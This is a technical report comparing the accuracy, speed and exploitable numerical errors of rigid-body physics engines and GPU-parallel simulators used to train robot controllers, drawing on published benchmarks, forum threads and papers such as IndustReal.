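MrOCW reports in *Physics causing jumps on humanoid robot on flat ground* that a G1 humanoid started to jump and slide as soon as it was placed on a flat floor in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim. A respondent on NVIDIA's forum blamed the robot's servos, which had very high stiffness and no damping by default. The respondent recommended a stiffness of about 1,000, some damping and, if necessary, a shorter timestep.

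The explanation fits the limit for stiff joints, but that limit applies only if the engine calculates servo torques at the start of the step, and no one in the thread says whether PhysX does. MrOCW also found that the robot behaved better on the CPU with a different solver, which suggests that the contact calculation contributed. The thread closed without anyone reporting whether softer servos fixed the problem.

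MrOCW had also trained a controller to keep the G1 balanced, but during evaluation the robot slid across the floor and lost its balance. The sliding reduced the controller's reward, so the controller wasn't exploiting the error. But the same robot also slid with no controller, so a controller rewarded for forward movement would have received reward for motion it hadn't learned to produce.

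## What comparisons of MuJoCo, Bullet, ODE, PhysX and Havok measured

The flying humanoid came from Bullet, the cartwheeling cheetah from MuJoCo and the sliding G1 from PhysX. Several teams have run the same scenes in several engines and measured accuracy, speed and predictability. Someone choosing an engine for training can't tell from these results which one leaves a controller the fewest errors to exploit. The two most detailed comparisons date from 2015 and 2016, and the engines have changed since.

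### Each engine against its own small steps

In 2015, Erez and colleagues, the developers of MuJoCo, compared it with Bullet, Havok, ODE and PhysX. A falling humanoid has no exact solution, so they used each engine as its own reference. They ran a scene with a timestep of 1/64 ms, repeated short pieces of it with longer steps of up to 32 ms, and measured how far the bodies ended up from their positions in the first run. The pieces had to be short because once two runs have drifted apart, further differences may be physically correct.

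In the four test scenes, an arm and hand with 35 degrees of freedom gripped a capsule and swung it around, a humanoid fell over and wriggled, a frictionless chain of five links swung freely, and 27 loose capsules dropped onto the floor. To treat the engines alike, the researchers allowed only hinge joints, and only spheres, capsules and a flat floor as collision shapes. This excluded corners and thin walls, the shapes that led to Sims's jumping creatures and the can that flew out of its basket.

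MuJoCo was the most consistent engine in all four scenes, by orders of magnitude, and PhysX and Havok were the least consistent. MuJoCo was also the fastest in the three scenes with jointed bodies. On the humanoid it computed 14,500 steps per second, compared with 9,100 for ODE and 5,000 or fewer for the others. In the scene with loose capsules, ODE computed 23,700 steps per second and MuJoCo was the slowest, at 3,600.

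The measure suits some engines better than others. MuJoCo defines its contact springs by a time constant in seconds, so the simulated floor stays the same when the timestep shrinks. ODE's floor has a stiffness of ERP/(*h* × CFM), where *h* is the timestep, so shrinking the step from 1 ms to 1/64 ms with ERP and CFM fixed makes the floor 64 times stiffer. Two ODE runs with different timesteps can therefore disagree because their floors differ in stiffness, even if the solver makes no errors.

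### How long a step the hand could take

For the grasping scene, Erez and colleagues also recorded the longest timestep at which the capsule stayed in the hand, testing only timesteps that differed by factors of two. Multiplying that timestep by the number of steps an engine computed per second gives the speed at which the engine could simulate a successful grasp.

| Engine | Longest step that held the capsule | Steps per second | Speed relative to real time |
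|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | 16 ms | 6,500 | 104 times faster |
| PhysX | 2 ms | 3,000 | 6 times faster |
| ODE | 1/4 ms | 6,000 | 1.5 times faster |
| Bullet | 1/32 ms | 2,900 | 11 times slower |

Havok is missing from the capsule test because the team couldn't get a servo working in it. Every other engine held the capsule when the time step was small enough, so the drops came from numerical error rather than from the physics each engine was approximating.

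Part of the difference may come from the servos. MuJoCo's built-in servo computed damping implicitly, from the velocity at the end of the step, while the team wrote servos with explicit damping for Bullet and ODE. The team used a stiffness of 0.4 N·m/rad and damping of 0.005 N·m·s/rad. With those values and an assumed fingertip mass of 5 g and length of 2 cm, the stability formula from the previous section gives a timestep limit of about 0.26 ms, close to ODE's result. Explicit damping can't explain why Bullet needed steps eight times shorter than ODE, since both used it.

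Erez and colleagues expected ODE to have difficulty at time steps above 1 ms even with implicit damping. They based this on experience from the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition in which ODE simulated the Atlas robot and grasping remained a problem for most of the project.

In the floating humanoid test described earlier, MuJoCo's Runge-Kutta integrator conserved energy orders of magnitude better than anything else tested. ODE conserved angular momentum very well, probably because it treats gyroscopic forces semi-implicitly. But Runge-Kutta's advantage disappeared in scenes with contact, where most of the exploits in this report occur.

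### Small changes with large effects

In *Predictable behavior during contact simulation*, Chung and Pollard (2016) used a modified version of the 2015 test software to compare whether small changes in the starting conditions produce correspondingly small changes in the result in Bullet, DART, MuJoCo and ODE. MuJoCo's developers provided the code, a trial licence and advice, but the results didn't particularly favour MuJoCo.

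Their main test has an exact answer. A 1 kg cube with 1 m edges starts tipping over one edge with a spin of 2.4688 rad/s, just too little to carry it over on flat ground. On a slope it tips over and lands on the next edge. If it neither bounces nor slides, its angular momentum about that edge is the same before and after the landing, which gives

ω⁺ = ω⁻ (cos 90° + 1/3) / (1 + 1/3) = ω⁻/4

The cube therefore keeps a quarter of its spin and a sixteenth of its kinetic energy. By the same reasoning it should roll once on slopes of 1 to 25 degrees, twice at 26 and 27 degrees, and forever at 28 degrees or more.

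The researchers ran 31 slopes from 0 to 30 degrees with a 1 ms step, trying many combinations of settings for each engine. They chose the settings that best matched the number of rolls while keeping the cube from wobbling sideways. Bullet's generalized-coordinate version matched the number of rolls best, and MuJoCo with its Euler integrator best balanced the two measures.

Even with these settings, isolated slopes gave strange results. In ODE, the cube rolled twice at 21 degrees instead of once, which required it to keep at least 33% of its spin at the first landing, or about 0.25 J more energy than it should have. In Bullet, the cube lost most of its spin at 26 degrees. In MuJoCo with Runge-Kutta, it tipped over on flat ground, though its starting spin was so close to the tipping limit that a tiny error would be enough.

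ODE's extra roll resembles the kind of error a learned controller would exploit. A learning algorithm rewarded for distance would learn to repeat it, even though an engineer testing slopes at five-degree intervals would have missed it. A check only for energy gains would also miss it, because the cube still lost energy in the landing, but less than it should have.

In another test, the researchers pushed the top of the cube in every direction with varying force, for 0.1 s each time, and recorded which side ended up on top. Gentle pushes gave regular patterns, but at about 50 N and above, the cube spent some time in the air and the patterns broke into small patches. Bullet was the least predictable, and once left the cube balanced on an edge. ODE and DART were the most predictable.

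MuJoCo did badly in this second test because its settings had been tuned for the first. The settings that best matched the slope results included a damping ratio of 0.5, which by the spring formula earlier in this report gives a fast impact a restitution of about 0.3. The exact solution has no bounce. Raising the ratio to 1 made MuJoCo's Runge-Kutta version more predictable, but it then matched fewer rolls. Settings that fit one kind of motion can therefore make the simulation of another worse, and a controller can produce that other kind.

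### Tests by the developers of RaiSim

SimBenchmark compares RaiSim, Bullet, ODE, MuJoCo and DART. Its creators, Dongho Kang and Jemin Hwangbo, disclose that they also developed RaiSim, which they had not yet released. RaiSim came first in four of the seven tests, and Bullet, ODE and MuJoCo in one each. Like MuJoCo's developers, they found that their own engine did best overall. Each team chose problems that its engine was designed to solve, so the rankings depend partly on the choice of tests, even if the measurements are correct.

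SimBenchmark's *Rolling test* gives a clear example of a friction error. A 10 kg box rests on the floor with 25 balls of 1 kg each on top, and a 150 N force pushes it diagonally. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, the floor can resist

0.4 × 35 × 9.81 = 137 N

so the box should move. In ODE and DART it stayed still. Kang and Hwangbo blame the pyramid-shaped friction cone, and the numbers agree. Split between two axes, the push is only 106 N along each, and an engine with a separate limit of 137 N per axis can hold that. When they applied the same force along one axis, the objects moved.

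Bullet was very accurate in this test, although Le Lidec and colleagues group it with the engines that limit friction separately along each axis, which produces a square limit. Either the tested version used a rounder limit, or its friction axes lined up with the motion, so some versions of Bullet may not use the square limit. MuJoCo's trajectory jittered, and the jitter grew with the timestep.

SimBenchmark's *Bouncing test* measured energy directly. Its perfectly elastic collisions should have conserved energy, but the total rose slightly over time because of errors in the contact impulses. MuJoCo was left out because its soft contacts gave no direct control over elasticity. A juggling controller could in principle use the extra energy from each bounce, though a slight increase over many bounces would help it little.

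In SimBenchmark's *ANYmal energy test*, a four-legged robot fell through the air with contact, joint limits, damping and motors switched off. MuJoCo's Runge-Kutta integrator was again the most accurate, and RaiSim's midpoint rule was the most accurate of the Euler methods, which require less computation. In the *ANYmal momentum test*, which included contact, ODE conserved momentum best, which Kang and Hwangbo attribute to its maximal coordinates.

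For most of the tests, SimBenchmark set error reduction, constraint softness and damping to zero. Kang and Hwangbo wanted to measure the solver itself, and they point out that error reduction adds an artificial force that conserves neither energy nor momentum. But Bullet drifts severely without it, so people who train robots usually leave it on. Turning it off removed one of the main ways a controller could gain energy from an overlap, so a good score doesn't show that the engine is safe when error reduction is on.

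### Consistent, realistic and exploitable

A self-consistency test, which compares an engine's results with its own results at a smaller timestep, can't detect errors that stay the same as the timestep shrinks. For example, MuJoCo's friction lets a body creep down a slope at a speed that depends on the contact settings but not on the timestep. A real block would stay put, but running the scene at 1/64 ms gives the same creep, so the test finds no error. Similarly, if an engine leaves out a force, its results converge to the motion without that force as the timestep shrinks.

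Checking an engine against reality requires recordings of real motion. Researchers have checked Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet this way by fitting their contact parameters to real impacts. For a cube tossed onto a table, the fitted simulators reproduced inelastic impacts well but not elastic ones. For the two-legged robot Cassie landing from a jump, they reproduced the overall motion with limited accuracy. Such a test can reveal the creep that self-consistency tests miss. However, it covers only recorded motions, and a controller that exploits an error makes a motion that no real robot can make.

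Exploitability depends on something else again. For a controller *π*, let *R* be the reward it earns. What it owes to a simulator error is

R_engine(π) − R_repaired(π)

where the second term is its reward after someone fixes the error. An accuracy test averages the size of the error over motions that the tester chose. Training instead searches for controllers with a high *R_engine*, and some of them may have a large gap even when the average error is tiny.

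An engine can have a smaller average error than another and still be easier to exploit. Suppose one engine wrongly removes 0.01 J from a robot on every step, and another is exact except on one step in 100,000, when it adds 2 J. The second engine's average error is 500 times smaller, so it ranks higher in any ordinary accuracy comparison. But a controller that learns to trigger the faulty step twice a second gains 4 W, enough to lift a 10 kg robot 4 cm every second. It can't gain energy from the first engine's error, which only removes energy.

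None of these comparisons searched for simulation steps with errors that a controller could exploit. The humanoid in the 2015 study followed fixed, wave-like motor commands, and the published error is an average over ten pieces of motion. The comparisons can still help identify errors that a controller might exploit, such as ODE's diagonal friction, but the most accurate engine isn't necessarily the hardest to exploit.

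Differences between engines also depend on the controller. Erez and colleagues mention an earlier study in which SIMBICON, a simple and robust walking controller, behaved much the same in ODE, Bullet, Havok and Vortex. A controller that works equally well in four engines probably doesn't depend on an error specific to one of them, although it could depend on an error they share.

### Damping that hides errors

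Game engines often add artificial damping, which slows every body slightly, as air resistance would. Erez and colleagues say this sacrifices accuracy for stability. The damping can also remove energy that a controller would otherwise gain.

The tumbling body in the previous section gained 0.19% of its energy per 2 ms step at 50 rad/s. Damping at a rate of 0.5 per second removes about 0.2% per step, which just cancels the gain. At 100 rad/s the gain is about 0.76% per step, but the damping still removes only 0.2%. A controller with a strong enough motor can therefore spin the body past about 50 rad/s, where it gains energy despite the damping. The same damping also removes 63% of a body's energy every second when its motion contains no error.

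According to the PhysX 4.1 documentation, as quoted by a user in the NVIDIA forum thread *Damping of a Revolute Joint*, robots simulated in generalized coordinates may need damping or velocity limits to remain stable at high angular speeds. The user had to choose between unwanted damping in generalized coordinates and joints that separated in maximal coordinates. Velocity limits are riskier than damping for training, because limiting one limb's speed can change the momentum of the whole robot.

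The 2015 comparison left out body-level damping as far as the engines allowed, and SimBenchmark set it to zero. Their results are therefore little evidence of how much protection an engine's normal damping settings provide.

### What has changed since

PhysX has changed the most in ways that affect these results. Erez and colleagues called it unsuitable for robotics where accuracy matters because it ignored Coriolis forces, and they made the same criticism of Havok. They also found that PhysX's joint-coordinate option didn't use real joint coordinates. PhysX 4 added a new solver, temporal Gauss-Seidel (TGS), and reduced-coordinate *articulations*, NVIDIA's name for robots described by joint angles.

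Current PhysX articulations appear to include Coriolis forces. In *Physics simulator options* on NVIDIA's forum, lowellm asked about this, and someone apparently on NVIDIA's staff said in an undated reply that PhysX integrates these forces for articulations but not for ordinary rigid bodies. A later version, PhysX 5.4.1, lets users turn on gyroscopic forces for an ordinary body, according to NVIDIA's *PxRigidBodyFlag* page. The corresponding option is off by default in a copy of PhysX's low-level interface that ships with the game engine Flax Engine.

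A robot arm and the object it throws can therefore follow different equations of motion in the same scene. If an engine leaves out the gyroscopic torque and keeps an object's spin constant, the object can't gain energy from a poor integrator, but its angular momentum changes direction with no outside torque. For the tumbling body with moments of inertia in the ratio 1:2:3 and equal spin about each axis, the angular momentum circles the spin axis at an angle of 22 degrees when it should stay fixed in space. A controller trained to throw and catch such an object would learn its timing from physically impossible motion.

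According to NVIDIA's *Articulations* guide, joints in an articulation have zero error by design. Their servos are implicit, so they don't limit the timestep as explicit servos do. This weakens the previous section's suggestion that stiff servos alone made the G1 jump, at least if the robot used PhysX's built-in servos. Closed loops still need extra joints that the solver must enforce, and NVIDIA's *Known Physics Limitations* warns that these joints can make a simulation unstable.

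Two warnings in the same list are relevant to checking a controller. With the TGS solver, PhysX can report a nonzero velocity for a joint that has come to rest, and the controller may be observing that value. PhysX can also report how far its solver is from convergence, but NVIDIA advises against relying on that figure.

*Conservation of angular momentum issue in Isaac Sim and Isaac Labs*, a report on NVIDIA's forum, describes how a closed loop can cause trouble in training. In the simulation, a four-legged robot with closed-loop legs floated without gravity or initial spin, moved its legs quickly, and then held them still. Moving the legs can turn a body that has no angular momentum, but the body must stop turning when the legs stop. About 40% of the simulated robots kept rotating at 2 degrees per second or more, and a tenth rotated at 5 to 15 degrees per second.

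Changing the timestep, the solver, the number of iterations and the hardware didn't fully fix the extra rotation, and its cause remains unconfirmed. The problem had been much worse while the author had accidentally limited rotation speeds to 1,000 degrees per second, which the legs regularly exceeded. That fits the momentum error that a speed limit should produce. The controller had to turn to a target and stay there, and the extra rotation prevented it from learning to hold still. It could have learned to use the same error if it had been rewarded for turning.

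Bullet has changed as well. In 2015, its generalized-coordinate version worked reliably only without contact, so most of the results describe the older maximal-coordinate code. Chung and Pollard ran the newer version with contact a year later, and SimBenchmark used it throughout. MuJoCo has since added new integrators and, in 2026 alone, changed how it handles spinning bodies three times. SimBenchmark described ODE's 2017 release as no longer actively maintained, so ODE has probably changed least. Chung and Pollard had no access to Havok and SimBenchmark didn't include it, so the Havok results here come from the 2015 study.

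Newer comparisons are narrower. The basket test by Zhou and colleagues in 2026 compared how PhysX, MuJoCo and Bullet respond to an overlap. *Grasp Contact Mechanics Benchmark*, by the developers of the MotrixSim simulator, compares MotrixSim with MuJoCo on how smooth and balanced grasp forces are, and on whether an object slips at the friction coefficient that Coulomb's law predicts. For a 1 kg object between two fingers pressing with 10 N each, that coefficient is 9.81/20, or 0.49. The slip test is a better test for exploitation than self-consistency, because an object that stays up at a lower coefficient is held by more friction than Coulomb's law allows.

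The table combines these results with those of earlier sections. It omits the exploits with the clearest causes, those of Sims's creatures and the drifting soft robots, because they happened in other simulators. An engine marked "Unknown" in the last column may still be exploitable, since people report exploits mostly from the engines they train in.

| Engine | Coordinates | Contact model | Friction model | Typical error | Documented exploit |
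|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | Generalized | Soft | Pyramid inside the cone by default, round cone optional | Creep, momentum error in fast limbs | Baker and colleagues report some without details; HalfCheetah cartwheel unconfirmed |
| Bullet | Generalized by default, maximal available | Hard, softness optional | Separate limits per axis, but accurate on the diagonal in SimBenchmark | Penetration drift without correction, irregular landings | Flying humanoid, cause unconfirmed |
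| ODE | Maximal | Hard, softness optional | Separate limits per axis | Joint drift, too much grip on the diagonal | Unknown |
| PhysX | Generalized for articulations, maximal for other jointed bodies | Hard | Separate limits per axis | False contacts at thin walls (5.3.1), unstable closed loops | Unknown; false contacts produced some successes by chance |
| Havok | Maximal in the 2015 tests, generalized optional | Unknown | Unknown | No Coriolis forces in 2015 | Unknown |
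| DART | Generalized | Hard | Separate limits per axis | Too much grip on the diagonal, crashes in complex scenes | Unknown |
| RaiSim | Generalized | Hard | Round cone | Friction not exactly opposed to sliding | Unknown |

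## Accuracy given up for speed in GPU-parallel simulators

The comparisons in the previous section ran one scene at a time. Many controllers now train in simulators that run thousands of copies of a scene at once on a graphics processor (GPU). *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 methods for training robot hands. Of the 60 that learned from a reward, 43 used a GPU-parallel simulator. Among the papers that gave the number of environments (separate copies of the robot and its task), the median was 8,192.

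Isaac Gym, NVIDIA's first GPU-parallel simulator, computed 150,000 environment steps per second for a simulated Shadow Hand, using 16,384 environments on one A100 GPU. If each step covers 1/60 of a second, the hand gets about 104 days of practice in an hour. To reach such speeds, engines take shortcuts that enlarge errors described in earlier sections.

### What a GPU needs from a simulator

A GPU is fastest when thousands of threads do the same operation on data of the same size. Contact doesn't fit this well, because the number of contacts changes from step to step and differs between environments. GPU engines therefore usually reserve a fixed amount of space for contacts. MJX, a version of MuJoCo for GPUs, is written in JAX, a Google library that requires the size of every array to be set before the program runs. As a result, according to Abuelsamen, the time MJX spends on contact depends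 on the number of possible contacts rather than the number that occur. Users lower the contact limits by hand to save time.

When a robot makes more contacts than the engine's limit allows, the engine leaves some out. Suppose the limit is eight contact points and a walker standing with both feet flat on the floor uses all eight, four per foot. If it also puts its hands down, either the hands or part of the feet get no support and sink. If all environments share one limit, robots falling over in some environments could make contacts disappear in another.

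A controller can also gain energy from the overlap that builds up when a contact is missing. Suppose a limb starts at rest and accelerates steadily into the floor for *N* steps without a contact. When the contact returns, the velocity correction described in the section on penetration pushes the limb out at *βN*/2 times the speed it had reached, where *β* is the fraction of the overlap that the engine tries to remove per step. With *β* = 0.2 and 20 missed steps, the limb comes out twice as fast as it went in, with four times the energy. A cap on depenetration speed would limit the gain.

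GPU simulators also mostly use single precision, which stores about seven significant digits, because GPUs handle it much faster than double precision. Rounding matters most far from the origin. If an engine lays out 16,384 environments in one world, 4 m apart in a square grid, the grid is about 500 m wide. At 300 m from the origin, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 0.03 mm apart. A body sliding at 5 mm/s moves only 0.01 mm in a 2 ms step, so its position rounds back to the same value every step and the body never moves. Giving each environment its own coordinates avoids this unless a robot travels a long way.

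Simplified collision shapes reduce the number of contact tests, but they fill in holes and add invisible corners. Longer timesteps let bodies sink further into each other before the engine detects the contact. In Isaac Gym, the Shadow Hand task uses a physics step of 1/120 s, so a fingertip moving at 1 m/s travels 8.3 mm per step.

A small iteration limit also saves time when environments run in lockstep, because one difficult contact problem can hold up all the others. But stopping early leaves contact forces wrong, so loads sink, joints bend past their limits and the friction limit is calculated from the wrong normal force. Solver error isn't random in the way sensor noise is, and if the same situation always produces much the same error, a controller can learn to rely on it. This weakens the common defence that a little solver noise makes a controller more robust.

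### Many short steps or many iterations

With a fixed amount of computation, a simulator can run more solver iterations per step or take more, shorter steps. *Small Steps in Physics Simulation* (Macklin et al., 2019) found that *n* short steps with one iteration each left less constraint error than one long step with *n* iterations. Short steps also reduced the artificial damping that implicit integration adds. The paper used a form of position-based dynamics, which moves bodies directly to satisfy constraints.

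A simplified example shows why. Suppose a joint holds up a weight, and each solver sweep leaves a fraction *ρ* of the joint's stretch. Gravity adds about *gh*² of stretch per step, so with *n* sweeps per step the joint settles at a stretch of

δ = gh² ρⁿ / (1 − ρⁿ)

The two options below use ten sweeps for every 20 ms of simulated time.

| Load on the joint | ρ | One 20 ms step, ten sweeps | Ten 2 ms steps, one sweep each |
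|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg hanging from a 10 g link | 0.99 | 37 mm | 3.9 mm |
| 1 kg hanging from a 1 kg link | 0.5 | 0.004 mm | 0.04 mm |

Dividing the time step by ten makes the stretch that gravity adds per step 100 times smaller. When the solver converges slowly, this more than makes up for running one sweep per step instead of ten. When it converges quickly, extra sweeps reduce the error more than shorter steps do, but the error is then too small to matter either way. Short steps therefore help most with light parts between heavy ones, where an iteration limit does the most harm.

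An engine can save time by detecting contacts once per full step and reusing them in every substep. A foot can then pass through a thin wall between checks, however many substeps the solver takes.

### Isaac Gym and Isaac Lab

Isaac Gym and its successor, Isaac Lab, run on PhysX, usually with the temporal Gauss-Seidel (TGS) solver. After each iteration, or sweep over the constraints, TGS moves the bodies forward by a fraction of the timestep and measures the constraints again. With four iterations, an 8 ms step behaves somewhat like four 2 ms steps with one sweep each. Changing the iteration count therefore changes both how well the solver converges and how finely it divides time.

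PhysX counts position iterations, which do most of the constraint solving, separately from velocity iterations, which correct the velocities afterwards. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of the can and basket, the benchmark used 10 position iterations and one velocity iteration. According to NVIDIA's list of known limitations, PhysX used to convert any velocity iterations beyond four into position iterations without warning. Release 105.1-5.3 of Omniverse Physics ended this, so a robot loaded from the same file can move differently before and after the update.

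Isaac Lab's paper gives no timestep or iteration count for any task, according to Abuelsamen. In *RL Policy Deployment on Isaac Sim fails*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, a user's exported settings include a 5 ms timestep, the TGS solver and between 1 and 255 position iterations. The user had trained a controller for a G1 humanoid in Isaac Lab but couldn't get it to work in Isaac Sim, although both run on PhysX and the user had matched the observations. Shortening the timestep didn't help. The failure could have many causes besides physics, so it isn't evidence that the controller had exploited a simulator error.

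The published results for these simulators are mostly about speed, which does not show how accurate the contacts were. *Isaac Gym* gives training times of 20 seconds for a four-legged "ant", 4 minutes for a humanoid and under 2 minutes for the real-world robot ANYmal. According to Abuelsamen, Isaac Gym took under an hour on one A100 to reproduce OpenAI's training of a hand to turn a cube, which originally took 30 hours on 6,144 CPU cores and eight GPUs.

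Faster simulation can also make more detailed geometry practical. *Factory* (Narang et al., 2022) extended Isaac Gym to simulate detailed parts such as nuts and bolts. It represents each part with a signed distance field, a grid that stores the distance from each point to the part's surface. This preserves threads and holes that a convex shape would fill in. *Factory* then reduces the many resulting contacts to a smaller set before solving them. It simulated 1,000 nut-and-bolt pairs in real time on one GPU, whereas the earlier standard was a single pair at one-twentieth of real-time speed.

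*Isaac Lab* (2025) describes later controllers, built on these methods, for about 80 assembly tasks. They succeed around 80% of the time both in simulation and on real robots. The similar rates suggest that the controllers don't depend heavily on errors in simulated contact, though the average could hide a few that do.

### Brax, MJX and MuJoCo Warp

Brax is a simulator written in JAX that can run at millions of steps per second on simple tasks such as the ant. It offers several ways of computing the physics, called pipelines, which make different errors:

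- The spring pipeline holds links together with springs. A joint with a stiffness of 5,000 N/m stretches by 1 cm under a 50 N load. Reducing the stretch to 1 mm takes ten times the stiffness, which needs a timestep about three times shorter for the same stability.
- The positional pipeline uses position-based dynamics. It is more stable than the spring pipeline, but its joints can still separate when the solver does too little work.
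- The generalized pipeline uses joint angles, so its hinges can't separate.

A controller trained on the same ant task in Brax may therefore have learned from any of three sets of errors. Users have reported non-physical contact behaviour in Brax, but these reports are not evidence that a controller learned to exploit it.

Brax and MuJoCo developers built MJX together. According to MuJoCo's documentation, Brax will use MJX for its physics and retire its own generalized pipeline. MJX lacks some of MuJoCo's features. It computes nearly the same contact forces as MuJoCo on a CPU when both solvers converge, but the forces can differ if the solvers stop early. A controller trained in MJX with few solver iterations can therefore encounter different forces in ordinary MuJoCo, even with the same robot file.

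MuJoCo Warp is a newer GPU version of MuJoCo, written with Warp, NVIDIA's tool for GPU programming in Python. Abuelsamen reports that it keeps MuJoCo's soft contacts but leaves out the projected Gauss-Seidel solver and the no-slip pass. The no-slip pass is one of the main ways to stop gripped objects from slowly creeping out of a hand. Without it, users can still reduce the creep by making friction stiffer.

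### Newton, Genesis and ComFree-Sim

Newton, which also runs on Warp, offers several solvers. One wraps MuJoCo Warp, while others use position-based methods or a different treatment of hard contact. Isaac Lab can now use Newton as well as PhysX. As Abuelsamen points out, readers of a paper that names only Isaac Lab can no longer tell whether the robot learned with PhysX's contact errors or MuJoCo's.

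Newton's documentation lists several changes that occur when a model goes to MuJoCo Warp:

- MuJoCo replaces a non-convex mesh with its convex hull, so a socket becomes a solid block. Newton's own collision detection can keep the hole, but the user has to select it.
- The conversion ignores joint speed limits. This avoids the momentum errors that speed caps cause, but it also allows faster limbs, for which integration errors are larger.
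- The rules for which shapes may touch fit into 32 groups. If a model needs more, the extra shapes collide with everything, with no warning. Parts of a robot that overlap by design could then push each other apart. Newton separately protects pairs of bodies whose shapes are all meant to ignore each other.

Newton keeps MuJoCo's limit of 100 solver iterations by default. Its environments, which it calls worlds, must all have the same bodies, joints and shapes, because the solver builds only the first one and copies it.

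Genesis World also combines several kinds of physics, including soft materials and fluids. People often quote extremely high speeds for it, but Abuelsamen found no speed figure in its README.

ComFree-Sim computes each contact force separately, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of contacts, while an iterative solver's grows faster. To isolate the effect of this change, Borse and colleagues used the same collision detection and integrator as MuJoCo Warp. In scenes with many contacts, ComFree-Sim ran 2 to 3 times faster than MuJoCo Warp on an RTX 4090 GPU.

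The disadvantage is that each contact is computed independently of the others. If the damping is set so that one contact point exactly stops a falling body, a body that lands flat on four points receives the full impulse from each. It arrives at 1 m/s and leaves at 3 m/s, with nine times its landing kinetic energy. Lower damping prevents this but makes a single contact too weak. A controller that can vary how many points of a robot's foot touch the floor could learn to exploit this difference in impulse.

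Borse and colleagues report that ComFree-Sim was about as accurate as MuJoCo Warp in their tests of penetration, friction and stability. One test dropped 125 small blocks, balls and other simple shapes into a pile. Their settings evidently work for such scenes, but dropping a pile doesn't test whether a learned controller could find landings where the settings fail.

### What the speeds measure

The published speeds are difficult to compare because they count different things.

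| Simulator | Reported speed | Scene and hardware | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 150,000 environment steps per second | Shadow Hand, 16,384 environments, one A100 | Physics, observations and rewards |
| Isaac Lab | Over 900,000 frames per second | Grasping with an arm and hand, 16,384 environments, eight RTX Pro 6000 GPUs | Also the training of the controller |
| Factory | 1,000 nut-and-bolt pairs in real time | One GPU | Physics |
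| ComFree-Sim | 2 to 3 times MuJoCo Warp | Many contacts, one RTX 4090 | Physics |

Abuelsamen also describes timings from MuJoCo Playground, a collection of training tasks for MJX. A task in which a hand turns an object ran about six times slower than one in which a simple gripper pushes an object, partly because the two tasks used different solver settings.

In the same collection, physics took a few percent of the training time, and updating the controller took most of the rest. If physics takes 5% of the time, running four times as many physics steps makes training only 15% longer. Some of the accuracy that users give up for speed may therefore save little time. The saving is larger in scenes with many contacts, where physics takes a bigger share of the time.

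### Few papers report penetration

Abuelsamen's survey of 15 simulators and engines finds that only the papers on ComFree-Sim and Dojo, a simulator designed for accurate hard contact, report how deeply bodies penetrate each other. The Isaac Gym paper doesn't contain the word "penetration". No engine paper gives a default timestep, though three give the timestep of a particular experiment.

The count of two is approximate. The survey's text defines the entry as whether the paper reports a depth, but its appendix defines it as whether a user's code can read the depth. The engine table also lists projected Gauss-Seidel as MuJoCo Warp's solver, although the text says MuJoCo Warp doesn't support it. The broader point still seems sound, because the few published depths come from very different situations, such as a humanoid dropped on a floor and a theoretical bound for a single point at rest.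 None is for a fingertip pressing on an object it holds, the case that matters most for a robot hand.

Papers on training hand controllers have the same gap. Abuelsamen found none that reported how far the hand sank into the object in the simulated physics the controller ran in. As a check, he reread a random 25 of the 85 papers he had classed as not addressing penetration and found no measurement he had missed. Statistically, up to 8 of the 85 could still contain one.

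A success rate can be misleading if the penetration depth isn't reported with it. Abuelsamen cites D-Grasp, a method for simulated human hands, whose developers noticed that deep penetration could raise the success rate because the object became "entangled within the hand mesh" and couldn't fall. He also describes a simulated handover between two robot hands with a reported success rate of 94%, which included episodes where the simulator failed to resolve the collision and the object passed through the giver's hand.

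These cases come close to exploitation because success depended on an error. But D-Grasp's observation is about grasps supplied as targets, and the handover result doesn't show whether the controller learned to cause the failures or just benefited from them.

### Pegs that sink into their sockets

*IndustReal* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is the clearest attempt to stop exploitation in Isaac Gym. The researchers trained a robot arm to put pegs into holes, using Factory's contact methods. The gap between peg and hole was 0.5 to 0.6 mm, so a peg that could sink 1 mm into the side of the socket might go in even when badly aligned. They warn that a controller can exploit inaccurate collisions in this way and then fail on a real robot.

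Their program placed 1,000 sample points on and inside the peg and measured the deepest penetration *d* in each training episode. They then tried two ways of using it. Filtering threw out any episode with more than 1 mm of penetration, so the controller learned nothing from it. Weighting multiplied the episode's reward by

1 − tanh(d/ε)

where *ε* sets how quickly the reward falls as penetration deepens.

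Each controller ran in 5,000 simulated trials. With both filtering and weighting, the success rate was 84.9 to 87.6%, depending on how much penetration was allowed in a successful trial. With only one of the methods, or neither, it was at most 40%.

This is good evidence that the combination helped, but it doesn't show that the ordinary controller was exploiting penetration. If it had learned to force pegs through the sides of sockets, it should have scored high when every insertion counted and low when only clean ones did, but it scored low in both cases. Penetration may instead have made the reward a poor guide during training. It is also unclear why the methods worked so much better together than separately, so luck in training may have contributed.

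The finished system succeeded on a real robot in 83 to 99% of attempts, depending on the task, over 600 trials. The final controllers therefore probably did not rely on simulated penetration, although other parts of the system also helped them transfer from simulation.

None of the cases described here involves a controller trained in Isaac Gym, Brax or MJX that lost its reward when someone fixed a specific error. The evidence that controllers exploit simulator errors is therefore weaker for GPU simulators than for Sims's creatures, even though GPU simulators run far more steps.

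### More samples and more variation

Running more environments gives a controller more chances to encounter a simulator error during training. Abuelsamen reports that the largest run of the DexPBT method took 320 billion environment steps. An error that occurs once in a billion steps would have occurred about 320 times in that run.

Large batches also make training more sensitive to small advantages. The learning algorithm averages results across environments before it adjusts the controller, and averaging over four times as many environments halves the random variation. Training can then reinforce a trick whose small gain in reward would have been hidden by noise in a smaller batch. But an accident in one environment out of 8,192 has little effect on the average, so an error has to raise the reward repeatedly before training reinforces it.

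Varying the physics across parallel environments also takes little extra compute. In MJX, according to MuJoCo's documentation, users can give each environment its own parameters by adding a dimension to the model's arrays. Suppose a trick gains 5 points of reward at one friction coefficient, used in a tenth of the environments, and loses 1 point at all the others. It loses 0.4 points on average, so training should discourage it.

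That protection fails if the controller's inputs reveal which environment it is in. Many methods first train a "teacher" controller that receives information a real robot wouldn't have, such as the exact friction and mass. The teacher could learn to use the trick only in environments where it works. A second controller, trained to imitate the teacher from camera images and joint angles, might copy the trick if those inputs reveal enough about the environment.

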